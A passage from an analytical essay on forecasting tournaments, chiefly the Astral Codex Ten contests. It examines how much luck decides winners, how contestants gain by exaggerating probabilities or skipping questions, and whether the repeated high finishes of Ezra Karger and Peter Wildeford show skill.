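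A better test would compare the returning winners with everyone else who entered both years. People who enter twice may be keener and more accurate than people who enter once, regardless of their first result. Alexander, an average entrant in 2022, came 400th in Blind Mode in 2023, close to the 395th place he gives for the returning winners. The comparison is imperfect because his rivals had benefited from seeing his forecasts in 2022. But if other middling entrants improved as much as he did, the winners' 88th percentile would be weak evidence of their skill.

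### Why the best forecaster often doesn't win

Skill may not decide who comes first among thousands of entrants, even if it matters a lot when comparing any two of them. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast missed the true probability in a random direction. When two contestants' typical errors differed by five points, the more accurate one usually beat the other about 75% of the time. But the contest winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate contestants never won.

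The best forecasters in this simulation give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' answers are scattered around theirs, and a few happen to err toward what occurs. If all 100 events have a true chance of 50%, someone who always says 50% has a total squared error of 25 whatever happens. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random for each event averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With hundreds of such people, some will finish well ahead.

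When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, more accurate contestants won more often, though less reliably than he thought most people would expect. He assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but ACX entrants often make the same mistakes. His simulations show that a contest of this size can easily have a mediocre winner, but they can't show how often this has happened at ACX.

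Adding questions to a contest would reduce the role of luck, but only slowly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates that a forecaster who is 10 percentage points off on every question has a 24% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 50 questions, the length of the 2023 contest. The chance falls to 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 in average Brier score. He estimated that it takes a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certain that the winner is the best forecaster, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

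The corrections to disputed outcomes in 2022 also changed the prizewinners in third, fourth and fifth place, but not in first or second. The organisers ended up honouring seven people for the top five places.

In *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, including Karger, propose a way to reduce this noise. Their method scores each person against a combined forecast from the other entrants, weighted toward those who proved accurate, instead of against the outcome. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible score under the usual rules. Their method would give that person a very good score if the combined forecast was 4%.

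On real forecasting data, this method predicted people's performance on other questions better than ordinary scoring did. Someone could apply it to the public ACX entries, but it could be unfair to a forecaster who was right when nearly all the other good forecasters were wrong.

### Gambling on first place

Entrants who care only about winning shouldn't report the probabilities they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically shift their probabilities toward 0% or 100%.

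*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival says 90%. If she answers honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely.

Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won the 2022 contest partly by gambling strategically. He told Astral Codex Ten that he modelled his chance of winning as the chance that his answers were accurate, divided by the number of competitors with similar answers. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies. So he gave the invasion and these effects higher probabilities than he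 would have if he had forecast each one separately. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

A made-up example shows why linked bets are attractive. Suppose an invasion has a 50% chance, and five other events each have an 80% chance if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% for each of the five, the honest answer, loses 3.5 points in total under the log score. Saying 80% for all five loses 2.5 points on average if there is an invasion and 6.7 if there isn't. A forecaster who does this scores worse on average, but has an even chance of gaining a point on everyone who answered honestly, enough to climb several percentiles in 2022.

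Kupyn's win therefore shows some skill, since he was right that others underrated an invasion. But he made several of his answers depend on one event, so his score is much weaker evidence of skill than the same score from someone who was right on many unrelated questions. He also credited "sheer luck". A few days before entering, he had talked to some people from the Philippines whose enthusiasm for the presidential candidate Bongbong Marcos surprised him, and he suspected this had raised his estimate of Marcos's chances.

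Zach Stein-Perlman, a forecaster and researcher at AI Impacts, came 8th that year and admitted to being overconfident on purpose. According to the entry form, people could gain nothing by answering dishonestly. He called this "totally false" because he cared about his chance of doing very well, not his expected score.

Not every strong contestant should exaggerate. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is far better than the other entrants can protect that lead by moving their forecasts closer to the others'. They also dispute Aldous's remark that honesty is best in the long run, because this incentive remains however many questions there are. But with thousands of entrants, probably nobody in the ACX contests can count on such a lead, so the incentive there is mostly to gamble.

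Entrants could also place highly by skipping questions. PPV, one of two people honoured for third place in 2022, skipped every question on which he expected to do no better than average, and so received Alexander's forecasts for those questions.

All of the top seven entrants in the 2023 Blind Mode contest skipped at least one question, compared with about half of all 2023 entrants. If skipping made no difference, the chance that all seven would have skipped was about 0.7%. Skipping probably helped, although people who skip may also be better judges in other ways. Knowing which questions to avoid is a skill, but a different one from being able to answer them.

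Witkowski and colleagues propose removing the reason to gamble by holding a lottery on each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. More accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning each lottery. If the events are independent, forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs. But the lotteries add more luck to the choice of winner, and Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used such a method.

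Spreading the prize money more widely is easier. In 2024 Metaculus paid $1,000 for first place and nothing below fifth, and noted that its other tournaments divide prizes in a way that fits proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts. Under its general rules, Metaculus (2025) divides prizes by an algorithm based on accuracy. The 2025 winners got only about $100 each from a pool of $10,000, so Metaculus had probably returned to something like that system. Entrants that year had less money to gain by gambling on first place, though they could still win Alexander's praise.

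### The records of Karger and Wildeford

The best evidence for lasting skill comes from people who keep finishing near the top. Aldous quotes an earlier study by Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row across hundreds of questions. But the organisers of the tournament in that study had put them in elite teams, which may have helped. In the ACX contests, Karger and Peter Wildeford have the strongest published records.

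| Entrant | 2022 (508 entrants) | 2023 Blind Mode (3,295) | 2023 Full Mode (460) | 2025 (2,975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Karger | 7th | Not reported | 5th or better | Not reported |
| Peter Wildeford | 20th | 65th | 12th | 1st |
| Scott Alexander | 54th percentile | 400th | Not reported | Not reported |

Karger outscored all but four entrants across both modes in 2023. He told Astral Codex Ten that he began with Manifold's prices and the superforecasters' Blind Mode answers. He kept only the superforecasters who gave the S&P 500 and Bitcoin a 30% to 80% chance of rising, because he thought anything else was unreasonable given how efficient markets are. He gave their answers less weight on questions where important news had come out since. He then changed the forecasts he strongly disagreed with, and ended up more than 15 percentage points from the average of his sources on at least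 six questions.

Karger beat Metaculus in Full Mode, where entrants could see its forecasts before submitting their own. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that this made his win less impressive, and anyone who copied a good combined forecast would have done well. But the other Full Mode entrants could copy too, and Karger beat nearly all of them. He also did better than the average of the superforecasters.

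His own judgment therefore seems to have helped, but much of the improvement may come from those six questions. Moving a forecast from 50% to 65% gains 0.26 points under the log score if the event happens and loses 0.36 if it doesn't. Six such changes could easily raise a score by luck.

Karger's two results alone don't quite rule out chance. If all of the top seven from 2022 had entered Full Mode and ranks were pure luck, there would have been a 7% chance that at least one finished in the top five of 460. Alexander thought Karger's performance was mostly repeatable skill, partly because Karger had also placed very highly in similar contests. Karger's 7th place in 2022 also supports this view, because the rules that year barred entrants from looking at markets.

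Wildeford's record is harder to explain by luck. If ranks were random, any given person would have had about a 1 in 1,300 chance of matching both his 2022 rank and his 2023 Blind Mode rank. That doesn't rule out luck, because 508 people entered the first contest. If they had all entered again, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them did as well as Wildeford by luck alone.

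The 2025 result changes this. The chance that any of the 508 would match his results in 2022 and 2023 and then come first out of 2,975 is about 1 in 7,500. This leaves out 2024, for which Alexander gave no rank, and the 2023 Full Mode result, which isn't independent because it used the same questions. Wildeford also came 14th of 421 in a separate survey about AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

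Wildeford's repeated high finishes are better evidence of skill than his single win in 2025, but they don't show that skill alone put him first that year. If the winner always came from the best 1% of entrants, about 30 people, and they were all equally good, each of them would still win only about one contest in 30.

### Winners with no forecasting record

Many other winners had little or no forecasting experience. The 2023 Blind Mode winner, "Small Singapore", never answered Alexander's emails, and the runner-up gave only the name Ian and an email address. The next three were a doctoral student in computer science, a lawyer who said he just follows the news, and a trainee surgeon with no forecasting experience.

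Most of Full Mode's winners were veterans, but the top scorer, the economist Douglas Campbell, said he had done little research and had checked Metaculus on a few questions. Campbell runs a prediction market, though Alexander hadn't heard of him as an exceptional forecaster.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* (2025) names the three 2024 winners who answered Alexander's email. ErrorMargin, a quantitative trader, had "only dabbled" in forecasting before, but built explicit models with a friend that year. Lasse Schettlinger was a master's student in economics who worked as a croupier, and J was a London options analyst. Two of the three worked in finance, where people estimate probabilities for a living, so someone new to forecasting contests may still have had practice. In 2025, Alexander didn't know any of the people who placed second to fifth.

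A win by an unknown forecaster is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because few entrants are well known. About 1.5% of entrants in 2023 were superforecasters. Even if each were ten times as likely as an ordinary entrant to reach the top five, superforecasters would fill only about 13% of those places, and about half of all top-five lists would include none.

One good forecaster's results can also vary widely. Entropic Thoughts lists its author's ranks in nine contests. He finished in the top 7% in eight of them, which luck can't plausibly explain. But he came 2nd of 838 in the last quarter of 2023 and 552nd of 709 in the next quarter.

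### Alexander's later view

By 2026 Alexander was citing the contest results as a reason for readers to rely on Wildeford's blog for geopolitics, as he often did himself. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Wildeford "regularly makes the top 20 or so".

In July 2026, however, he still wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that every forecasting competition "involves a heavy dose of luck". He compared the top ten people in the spring Metaculus Cup with the standings in the summer Cup, which was still under way. Only two of the ten, benshindel and MarcosO, were in the top ten again. One bot had also dropped from third in spring to 40th.

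Two of the spring top ten finished in the top ten again, far more than luck alone would produce. Alexander didn't say how many people entered, but if about 500 did, we would expect an average of 0.2 to repeat by chance. With the correlation of 0.5 from the 2022 winners' results, we would expect between one and two.
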